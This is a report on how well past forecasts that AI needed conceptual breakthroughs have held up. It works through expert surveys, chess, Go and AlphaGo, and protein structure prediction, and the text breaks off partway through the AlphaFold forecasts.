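# How well have forecasts that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs held up?

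## What these forecasts claim and how to judge them

Forecasters often argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will not manage some task until a researcher thinks of something fundamentally new, and conclude that success is a long way off. Experts have made this argument about board games, language, mathematics and driving, among other things. Machines have since mastered many of these tasks, so we can check how well the argument has held up.

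John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, made one of the best-known remarks of this kind. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, traced it to a 1977 article. McCarthy said there that AI still needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and he thought this would take "five to 500 years".

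A forecast that AI needs a conceptual breakthrough can combine a *necessity claim*, that nobody can reach a milestone without a fundamentally new idea, with a *date claim* about when somebody will reach it. Forecasters often infer the date from the missing idea, and that inference can fail even if the necessity claim is right. Suppose someone in 2000 says that a task needs a new idea and so no machine will do it before 2050. If a graduate student has the idea in 2003 and the machine works in 2005, the forecaster was right that the task needed a new idea but wrong by decades about the date. The date could instead prove right and the necessity claim wrong, if a machine first does the task in 2050 by running old methods on cheap chips. Inferring a definite date from a missing idea requires an estimate of how long such ideas usually take to turn up, which some models try to supply. Even with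 a good estimate, the date can be wrong because the task needed no new idea.

McCarthy seems to have recognized this. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) gave the same range of five or 500 years, adding that bigger neural networks and computers a thousand times faster would not be enough. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, reported that most researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and concluded that nobody could predict the date, which is different from saying "not for a long time". McCarthy also thought that computers had been fast enough 30 years earlier, if only people had known how to program them. A range running from 1982 to 2477 is nearly impossible to refute, but the claim that new ideas are necessary is much easier to refute.

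### Terms

Most of the systems in the later cases are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the computer works through examples, measures how wrong the network's output is, and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, so programmers do not write the network's rules by hand. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For language models, a common estimate is six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion fragments, so its training compute was roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

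The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central step, attention, calculates for each word in a passage how much weight to give other words, and mixes in information from them accordingly. Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word at a time. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits graphics chips and makes very large training runs practical. A *large language model* is a neural network, now nearly always a transformer, trained to predict text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

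Arguments about old forecasts tend to get stuck on whether an idea was really new, so this report defines a *conceptual breakthrough* as an idea that nobody had published at the time of the forecast, and without which no affordable amount of computing or data would have reached the milestone. Public-key cryptography is a clear example from outside AI. In 1970, nobody had published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a tapped line, and faster computers would not have produced one. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method in 1976.

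A *new combination* is a system built from parts that were known at the time of the forecast but that nobody had yet put together in that way. AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition in 2012, combined a type of neural network from the 1980s with graphics chips and a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A forecaster in 2010 could have known about all three. *Incremental engineering* means many small improvements to known methods, none of them decisive alone. Speech recognition advanced this way through the 1990s, as researchers kept refining a statistical method from the 1970s.

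*Scaling* means getting better results from a known method by using more computing power, more data or a larger model. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's 2023 essay on AI forecasting, gives the example of PaLM, Google's 2022 language model. PaLM's technology was no more advanced than GPT-3's, but Google trained it with more computing power and it performed better.

Whether an idea counts as a breakthrough depends on when the forecaster was speaking. The transformer was unpublished in 2015 and familiar by 2019, so the same language model might support a 2015 claim that AI needed a breakthrough but refute the same claim made in 2019. To support such a claim, the new idea must also have been necessary. An idea that halves the cost of training is valuable, but a developer with twice the money could have done without it. Judging necessity means guessing how a machine that nobody built would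 have performed, so it will often be less certain than judging whether the idea was new.

Three questions apply to every case:

1. Did the milestone come earlier or later than forecast?
2. What did the successful system use that did not exist at the time of the forecast?
3. Does that count as a conceptual breakthrough by the definition above?

It helps to list a system's new ingredients before judging them, because two people can agree on the whole list and still disagree about whether anything on it was necessary.

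### Selection and redefinition

People quote old forecasts that make a good story. They remember experts who said a machine would never do something and lived to see it done, but mostly forget those who called a problem hard and were right for forty years.

Muehlhauser found several forgotten forecasts. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer, one in which no single component had an easily described job, and that designing it might take "very penetrating insights". This looks at least partly right, because the networks that now recognise images do spread their work over many components, though they run on ordinary digital hardware. In 1963 Shannon wrote, correctly, that simulated nerve nets were unlikely to do anything spectacular for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in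 neurophysiology. John Pierce of Bell Labs heard McCarthy argue for optimism at the same 1961 discussion and replied that he was "not at all converted". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a much ruder critique of the field in 1965. Muehlhauser expected it to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct about the methods of the time.

Any list of milestones that machines have already reached has a less visible bias. It omits necessity claims about things machines still cannot do, which have not failed, and so makes the pessimists look worse than they were. Even systematic collections of forecasts can be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These may have been the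 forecasts that were easiest for the collectors to find.

Some early experts were too optimistic. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrongly predicted in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years was also much too early. By 1984 Minsky had become much more cautious. He and Roger Schank told *Fortune* magazine that the fashionable commercial systems ran on 20-year-old techniques which cheaper computers had made practical, and that significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming. Early opinion was also divided. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it was more than 50 years away.

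Some of the famous quotations are also unreliable. A 1970 article in *Life* quotes Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied having said it.

Redefinition is a problem because "breakthrough" is a vague word. Someone defending the claim that a breakthrough was necessary can apply the word to whatever the winning system used, while a critic can find an older paper behind almost every component and say there was nothing new. Both can argue this plausibly, which is the main reason to fix the definition in advance and tie it to the date of the forecast.

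A subtler version changes the milestone instead. McCarthy complained that chess programs had reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He thought that if a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people, its designers must not understand the mechanisms. He may well be right, and the complaint is reasonable from someone who wanted scientists to learn about intelligence from chess. But it means that no success from scaling can count against the claim that new ideas are necessary, because heavy computation is treated as evidence that an idea is still missing. If the original forecast was about winning at chess, it should be judged by whether a computer won, regardless of how much computation it used.

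### A check on picked examples

One way to avoid the selection problem is to use a list of milestones fixed in advance, such as the one in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted the researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The questionnaire covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and at least 24 people answered on each. Respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 within ten years.

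Alexander scored the list in 2023 and was impressed. He found that the experts had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, with no consistent lean towards optimism or pessimism. The only milestone they had been 90% sure of that failed to happen in time was AI beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds.

The count does not quite match Alexander's own table, where at least seven forecasts were too early. Five milestones were overdue (phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, a test of learning Atari games quickly, and laundry), and two more (sorting long lists and answering simple factual questions) had arrived a year late.

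A second and more important flaw is that Alexander apparently used the answers to only one of the survey's two question wordings. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and others for the chance of reaching it by a given year. The second wording tends to produce later dates, and the published figures average the two. Alexander apparently used only the first, so he credited the experts with dating high-school history essays to 2023, which was exactly right, when the published estimate was 2026. With the published medians and Alexander's own dates for AI's achievements, at least eight milestones, mostly language and coding tasks, came a year or more sooner than forecast, and four (three games and the laundry) were overdue. The experts therefore look moderately too cautious overall, and the even split depends on which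 wording is used.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, did a separate count a few months before Alexander's. Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about nine milestones by then, and judged that AI had met ten, with a plausible range of seven to 15. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, which Levermore soon corrected to 0.21 after changing two judgements. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25, so the forecasts did a little better than that. Making every forecast timeline 1.5 times longer or shorter worsened the score.

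Levermore also pointed out that the original question was about what would be feasible, meaning what a well-resourced lab could do within a year if it chose to, but scorers can only see what labs have done and disclosed. The lack of a reported success at Angry Birds may be due more to what labs found worth attempting than to any missing idea.

The experts did far worse when Grace's team repeated the questions in 2022. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came sooner than the 2022 median forecast, and none came on time or late. Some had already happened when the respondents put them years in the future. ChatGPT achieved five more about three months after the survey closed, against forecasts of four to ten years. Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, and give much the same number whenever someone asks. This fits the evidence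 reasonably well, since the typical forecast date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. If he is right, many forecast dates really reflect how hard people think a problem is.

Both scorings predate AI's main results in mathematics. The 2016 respondents expected two mathematical milestones to take longest. Their median forecasts were 34 years for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for undergraduates, and 43 years for routinely proving theorems fit for top journals.

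The surveys are good evidence about dates, but they did not require respondents to say whether a milestone needed a new idea, so the results cannot directly test necessity claims. There is also little other evidence of this kind. A review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists a shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Individual cases in which forecasters gave their reasons are better evidence about necessity claims.

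## Chess and Go

Forecasters got chess wrong in both directions. In 1957, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would need general intelligence, and might well get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Of the two, only Hofstadter claimed that something necessary was missing, and he gave no date.

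The two forecasts may stem from the same belief. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, many early AI researchers thought that discovering the essence of great chess playing would also mean discovering the core of human intelligence. Someone who believed this would expect a chess champion soon if general intelligence seemed close, and late if it seemed far away.

### How Deep Blue won

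The standard chess program searches a *game tree*. It lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. Since a chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, the tree grows about 35 times larger with each *ply* (one move by one player). At some depth the program stops and scores each position with an *evaluation function*. *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (Johnson, 1997), a *New York Times* article, explains that this is a fairly simple formula. A pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, adjusted for the pieces' positions and the king's safety. The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest. Claude Shannon described this scheme in 1950.

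*Alpha-beta pruning* greatly reduces the number of positions a program must search, without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it at least a pawn ahead. It then considers move B, and the first reply it examines wins a knight for the opponent. It can reject B without examining other replies, because the opponent already has one that makes B worse than A. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, pruning cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root. Without pruning, a 14-ply search would cover about 4 × 10²¹ positions. Johnson puts the figure with pruning at 50 or 60 billion.

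Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second on custom chips. At that speed, 55 billion positions take about five minutes. Its programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand and gave it a library of standard openings. They also added refinements of their own, such as searching further along lines where one reply is clearly best. Someone in 1979 could have known about all the main parts, so in this report's terms Deep Blue was scaling plus incremental engineering. It could do nothing except play chess, so Hofstadter was wrong about what the milestone needed.

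Simon misjudged how long the known approach would take. Chess programs improved at a steady pace, usually measured in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports one estimate of about 40 Elo points a year from 1960 to the early 1990s, and finds about 50 a year between 1985 and 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth more than ten years of ordinary progress between 1984 and 2018. Anyone who extrapolated the trend in the 1980s would have made a better forecast than Simon or Hofstadter, without any theory of what chess requires.

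### Why the same recipe failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing identical stones, one side black and the other white, on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them and wins by controlling more of the board. The rules are simpler than chess's, but the tree of possible games is far larger. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) estimates that a typical chess game has about 35 legal moves per turn and lasts 80 turns, while a typical Go game has about 250 and lasts 150. That makes roughly 10¹²³ possible sequences for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. Johnson calculated that a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue, looking 14 plies ahead with pruning, would need a year and a half for each move.

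Even that search would not have helped much, because nobody had a usable formula for scoring the positions it reached. All Go stones are worth the same, and counting the territory each side holds can mislead badly, since one stone may turn a large enclosure into a large capture. Hans Berliner, an expert on computer chess, told Johnson that losing a single pawn decides perhaps 99% of games at world championship level, whereas a Go player can lose a whole battle at the edge of the board and still win. Strong players judge whether a group of stones is "alive" (safe from capture) or "dead" by a sense of pattern that takes years to acquire and that programmers could not write down.

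David Fotland, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, gave his program The Many Faces of Go about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas such as "attack a weak group". These cut the number of moves it considered from about 200 to between five and ten. It was one of the strongest Go programs of 1997, but an amateur with about a year's experience could beat any of them.

### The Go forecasts

Johnson's article contains the most famous Go forecast. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat humans at Go, because a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. He based his timeline on how weak the programs were and did not name an idea they lacked.

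In the same article, Fotland said that "brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a programmer would have to make the computer "play smart like a person". He didn't predict when this would happen. The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002) reported that five years later he still thought a strong Go program would teach researchers more than a strong chess program about making computers think like people. Johnson wrote that victory over a Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as real intelligence. Hofstadter had thought something similar about chess.

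In 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would beat a top player without a handicap. Coulom, probably the world's best-informed person on the subject, offered only a timeframe of maybe ten years and added that he did not like making predictions.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Hut's estimate was too long by about 80 years and Coulom's by about eight.

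Go experts as a whole made better forecasts than those two quotations suggest. Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, extended the trend line in 2011 and expected superhuman play in about four years. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who worked on a leading program called Fuego, wrote in *Go-bot, go* (2014) that they expected programs to eventually match the best humans if researchers kept refining existing methods, though they gave no year. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed the win over a professional to be "at least a decade away". Two of the three works they cite for this date from 2000 and 2002, when a forecast of "at least a decade" would have been right.

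### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs first became strong when programmers stopped trying to write a formula for evaluating positions. From about 2005, several groups had the computer judge a position by finishing the game many times with random moves and counting the wins. If random play wins 73% of the time after move A and 54% after move B, A is probably better. These quick simulated games are called *rollouts*. Programmers had already used them in backgammon in the 1990s, but simply averaging their results had produced only weak amateur play in Go.

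The new idea was to use the results so far to decide where to simulate next. Coulom published a method of this kind in 2006, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a widely used rule for choosing moves in the same year. The method is now called *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program repeats four steps, which Schaeffer and colleagues describe:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves down the tree to a position at its edge.
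2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Record the win or loss at every position on the path back to the start.
4. Add a new position to the tree.

Choosing the most promising move in the first step involves a trade-off. The program should mostly study moves that have done well, but a good move may have had bad luck in its first few rollouts. The usual rule gives each move the score

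win rate + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations run from the position so far, n is the number that began with this move, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. The program picks the move with the highest score. For example, suppose it has run 100 simulations over three moves and c is 1:

| Move | Simulations | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
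| A | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.277 | 0.977 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.392 | 0.892 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.679 | 0.979 |

Move C has the worst record, but the program has hardly tried it, so it narrowly gets the next simulation. If C loses, its score falls to 0.920 and the program goes back to A. If C wins, its score rises to 1.011 and it gets another simulation. Over many thousands of simulations, the tree grows much deeper along the good lines than elsewhere. At the end the program plays a move with a long record of success, because a move that won 65,000 of 100,000 simulations is a safer choice than one that won seven of ten.

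A program of this kind can play surprisingly well knowing only the rules. In August 2009 Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, Crazy Stone later beat a top professional who gave it a four-stone handicap (four free moves at the start). *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports that programs improved by a bit under one handicap stone a year in a computer challenge that ran until 2000, and by about one a year on an internet Go server afterwards. But Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2014 that progress had slowed again.

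### AlphaGo

The next step was to train neural networks to predict experts' moves. Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair had tried this in 2008. According to a University of Alberta timeline, DeepMind and a group at the University of Edinburgh had independently done it with much larger networks by early 2015. Such a network processes the board much as an image-recognition network processes a photograph, and gives a probability for every legal move. Networks trained only to copy experts won about one game in nine against good open-source search programs, even though they did not look ahead.

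To build AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind first trained a 13-layer *policy network* on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. They then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting its parameters to make moves from won games more likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

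The third stage produced a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position. This was the evaluation function that Go programmers had lacked. The researchers first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised them, with an average squared error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on games it had not. Successive positions in one game differ by a single stone but share a result, so the network could score well by recognising the game. The team then generated about 30 million games of self-play and took one position from each. After training on these, the network's errors on seen and unseen positions were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. One evaluation by the trained network was almost as accurate as finishing the game many times with the improved policy network, and used a 15,000th of the computation.

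AlphaGo used both networks inside Monte Carlo tree search, and its rule for choosing moves was a variant of one that Christopher Rosin had published in 2011:

average value + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

N and n are again numbers of simulations, and P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. In a position with 100 simulations so far and c set to 1, an untried move with a probability of 30% gets a bonus of 3, while one with a probability of 0.3% gets 0.03. Values only run from −1 to 1, so the program will try the first move almost at once and may never try the second. The policy network therefore makes the tree narrower. The value network makes it shallower, because the program can evaluate a position without searching to the end of the game. AlphaGo's estimate for each new position was the average of the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout.

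AlphaGo's search worked better with the original policy network, which was trained to imitate human moves, than with the stronger version trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans consider a wider range of good moves, while self-play had trained the network to favor a single one.

DeepMind also ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. Each version had five seconds a move on a machine with 48 CPUs and eight GPUs, and was rated on a scale that put Fan Hui at 2908.

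| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, complete | 2890 |
| Without value network | 2416 |
| Without rollouts | 2177 |
| Without policy network | 2077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 |
| Zen (another leading program) | 1888 |
| Value network and search only | 1655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1517 |
| Rollouts and search only | 1457 |

No single part accounts for the result. Removing the rollouts, the policy network or the value network lowers AlphaGo's rating by between 470 and 820 points, and a version with only one of the three is weaker than the programs then on sale. The version with only rollouts and search, essentially the 2006 method, is weaker than Crazy Stone, probably because AlphaGo's rollouts contained less hand-written Go knowledge. Adding the policy network puts it about 490 points above Crazy Stone, and adding the value network as well gains another 474.

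AlphaGo's strength also depended on hardware. In a separate test with two seconds a move, it rated 2181 with one GPU, 2738 with two and 2890 with eight. The drop with one GPU looks too steep to be explained by speed alone, and may have come from the two networks sharing a chip. The distributed version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs and rated 3140, so increasing the hardware more than twentyfold added 250 points over the eight-GPU version. Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs for the first policy network, a day for the self-play version and a week for the value network.

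This was a large amount of computing, but AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, and it spent far more computation on each one.

### What AlphaGo Zero did without

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which showed which of these ingredients were unnecessary. It learned without human games and was given only the positions of the stones, not the extra information about captures and liberties that programmers had designed for AlphaGo. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the program used no rollouts.

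AlphaGo Zero started with random play. At each move it ran a tree search guided by its network, and the search usually found better moves than the network had proposed. Training then adjusted the network to propose the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner. A better network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. According to *Truth from zero* (2017), its measured rating was 5185, more than 1,500 points above the best humans, and the only information it had besides the rules was that the board is symmetrical. A more general version, AlphaZero, soon played 100 games of chess against the champion program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72.

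Superhuman Go therefore required neither human expertise nor the random games that had made the 2006 method look strange. Search was much harder to remove. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of about 3,055, which is professional level but about 2,000 points below the full system, and even that network had learned by imitating searches. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a Facebook reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go, found that doubling the amount of search still added about 200 Elo points to a fully trained program.

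Enormous computing budgets turned out to be less necessary than they first seemed. Okun, reporting from the Ke Jie match in 2017, wrote that the version of AlphaGo playing there ran on a single machine and used a tenth of the computation of the one that had beaten Lee Sedol. Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher, spent part of a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) that KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, cut the computing needed to train a very strong player from scratch by a factor of 40. He thinks a few thousand dollars of rented computing is now enough for what once took a research team and millions of dollars.

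### Breakthrough or new combination?

The best argument for calling AlphaGo a conceptual breakthrough is its value network. Programmers had spent decades looking for a way to score Go positions, and many had concluded that none was practical. In 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues, leading experts in the field, still thought it best "to skip the evaluation process entirely". A year later DeepMind had a value network that could evaluate a position in a few milliseconds and added hundreds of Elo points to AlphaGo's strength. Jang says AlphaGo's "core conceptual breakthrough" was using neural networks to make the search manageable.

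The best argument against calling AlphaGo a conceptual breakthrough is that its main methods had already appeared in work its paper cites. Researchers had trained networks to judge positions through self-play in backgammon and small-board Go by 1994. They had combined learned evaluations with Monte Carlo tree search in 2007, trained networks similar to AlphaGo's to copy expert moves in 2008, and published the rule for weighting moves by prior probability in 2011. Image recognition results in 2012 had shown what larger networks could do. DeepMind added scale, the trick of taking one training position per game, and a great deal of engineering to make slow networks and a fast search work together. Silver and colleagues called their training a "novel combination" of methods. Others were also close behind. In late 2015 two researchers at Facebook combined a move-predicting network with tree search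 and reached a strong amateur level, and a new version of Zen with neural networks reached a higher level in January 2016.

Measured against Coulom's forecast, AlphaGo was a new combination of existing ideas, since every main idea in it was in print by 2014. It also fails the other half of the definition, though less clearly, since older methods might have succeeded with more computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that each doubling of computing added roughly 100 Elo points to Go programs of the 2006 type. Crazy Stone was 979 points below Fan Hui, so closing the gap would take about ten doublings, or a thousand times the 32 processors it ran on, which Google could have assembled. However, the gain from each doubling was shrinking, clusters of separate machines did worse than a single large one, and the best humans were several hundred points above Fan Hui. Succeeding with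 the older methods may well have been impossible in practice, and nobody tried to do it with that much computing.

The answer for 1997 is different, because Monte Carlo tree search was still nine years away. Alpha-beta search with a hand-written formula never came close to beating professionals, and no affordable computer would have changed that. Fotland was right that Deep Blue's kind of brute force would not work and that programmers needed another method. Monte Carlo tree search is a good candidate for a conceptual breakthrough by this report's definition, but not a certain one, since a strong value network might have worked with an older form of search. Fotland was less right about what the new method would be like. Random rollouts are nothing like human thought. The policy and value networks do a job similar to a master's intuition, but they did not produce general intelligence, and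 researchers later found bizarre strategies that beat even superhuman Go programs.

So the 1997 claim that a breakthrough was necessary was largely correct, but the hundred-year forecast in the same newspaper article was off by 80 years. One new idea appeared within a decade, and the remaining progress came from combining it with neural networks and faster chips. Rich Sutton later used chess and Go as his leading examples in "The Bitter Lesson", an essay arguing that general methods and more computing beat hand-written expertise.

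### How far ahead of the trend was AlphaGo?

In a 2021 discussion published with Cotra, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AlphaGo, even if it was a new combination, arrived much sooner than anyone could have expected. Christiano argued that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached an amateur grade of 4 or 5 dan in 2012. One dan is about one stone, or 230 Elo points on DeepMind's scale. He estimated that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, and attributed one of those stones to its extra hardware. By that count, AlphaGo arrived almost exactly on schedule.

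DeepMind's figures suggest a somewhat larger jump. DeepMind put Crazy Stone and Zen at 6 dan in 2015, and the distributed AlphaGo 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, which is more than five stones. That makes a gain of six or seven stones since 2012, or five or six after subtracting one for hardware. The long-run trend would have given three or four. AlphaGo was therefore perhaps two years ahead of the trend when it beat Fan Hui. Its lead over rival programs was larger, about four stones on a single machine, because their progress had slowed.

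AlphaGo Zero was much further ahead of schedule. Christiano first estimated five or six years, then recalculated using Elo ratings. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, which at 200 points a year is 16 years of progress in about five. After adjusting for hardware (at least two years) and for self-play, which exaggerates rating gaps, he settled on about ten years ahead.

Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of progress. He suspected that someone might have picked, in hindsight, a measure that made the result look predictable, and he thought that going from a 5-dan amateur to a top professional in four years was a huge leap. Christiano answered that he used "stone" only to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo. His answer is fair but limited, and the ten-year figure he reached with Elo supports a good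 part of Yudkowsky's point.

Yudkowsky also says, in a passage quoted on the wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". If he is right, a forecaster who correctly sees that no big idea is missing can still be badly surprised by the date. The size of the effort probably explains part of the jump. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the earlier Go programs. AlphaGo's paper has 20 authors, who had Google's computers to work with. Coulom's ten years was a reasonable guess at how long people like him would have needed, since a program gaining 200 points a year from Crazy Stone's rating would have passed Fan Hui in about 2020 and the best humans a few years later.

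## Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred, of 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and a biologist who knows the shape can often work out what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) traces the prediction problem to a 1961 experiment in which Christian Anfinsen unfolded a protein and it folded again. The sequence of amino acids must therefore largely determine the shape, so in principle a computer could calculate the shape from the sequence. Measuring a single protein's shape in a laboratory can take years.

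In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions relative to its neighbour, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion a second would take about 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in seconds or less. This is known as *Levinthal's paradox*. The usual explanation is that a partial fold that lowers the protein's energy tends to persist and makes the next step more likely, so the search is not random. According to *AI revolutions in biology*, a 2021 essay, researchers thought the number of shapes made prediction from sequence alone intractable. Go had also looked hopeless because of the number of possible games, and in both cases the successful program avoided searching nearly all of the possibilities.

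Since 1994, biologists have compared prediction programs every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). According to CASP (2026), the organisers find laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure and publish only its sequence. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors later compare them with the measured structure, so nobody can tune a program to the answers.

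The main score, GDT (global distance test), runs from 0 to 100. The predicted structure is laid over the real one to find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and GDT is the average of the four percentages. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) A prediction with 50% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 77.5. CASP's organisers informally treated a prediction scoring about 90 as being as accurate as a structure determined by experiment.

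### From stagnation to AlphaFold

Early programs occasionally did very well, but average scores barely moved. Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* shows a model of one protein from the 2004 contest that lay within 1.5 ångströms of the real structure. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) describes about ten years of almost complete stagnation on the hardest targets before 2012.

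Progress resumed when researchers learned to use evolutionary evidence to infer a protein's shape. If a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one, a mutation that reverses one charge may stop the protein from working unless the other changes too. Related species therefore tend to carry matching pairs of changes, and a program that compares thousands of related sequences can find positions that vary together and infer that they touch. Biologists had tried this in the 1990s, but their statistical models were too simple. Better models appeared around 2011, and the 2016 contest showed how well they worked. By then researchers were also using neural networks to refine the predicted contacts.

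DeepMind first entered the contest in 2018. Its program, AlphaFold, used the kind of network common in image recognition to predict the probability of each possible distance between every pair of amino acids. It turned these probabilities into an energy function, which was lowest when the distances in the chain matched the predictions, and adjusted the chain step by step to reduce the energy. AlQuraishi reports that DeepMind's team had started with more elaborate folding methods and discovered halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough. Jinbo Xu, a computer scientist, had independently published a way to predict distances a few weeks before the results came out.

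*Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, an anonymous blog post (automatic-ally, 2018), estimates that the best average GDT on the hardest proteins rose from about 40 in 2016 to about 58 in 2018. AlQuraishi put the gain at 1.8 times the recent average gain from one contest to the next.

### What people forecast

AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who had entered his own program, also made the most useful dated forecast, in December 2018. He calculated that if the trend continued, the best program would average about 85 on the hardest proteins after two more contests, or four years. He would then consider the problem solved for a protein's overall shape. But he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue, "at least not without new conceptual breakthroughs". He argued that waiting would not help, because experimental structures were not appearing any faster. He also suspected that people had left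 the contest a bit too optimistic, because DeepMind's arrival in the field could not be repeated.

Others at the time were less specific. The anonymous blogger, working from AlQuraishi's post, noted that about two more improvements of the same size would bring the score close to 100. *AlphaFold*, a post on the blog of the online protein-folding game Foldit, said the problem was "still far from 'solved'" and that the AlphaFold system often struggled with proteins that have few known relatives.

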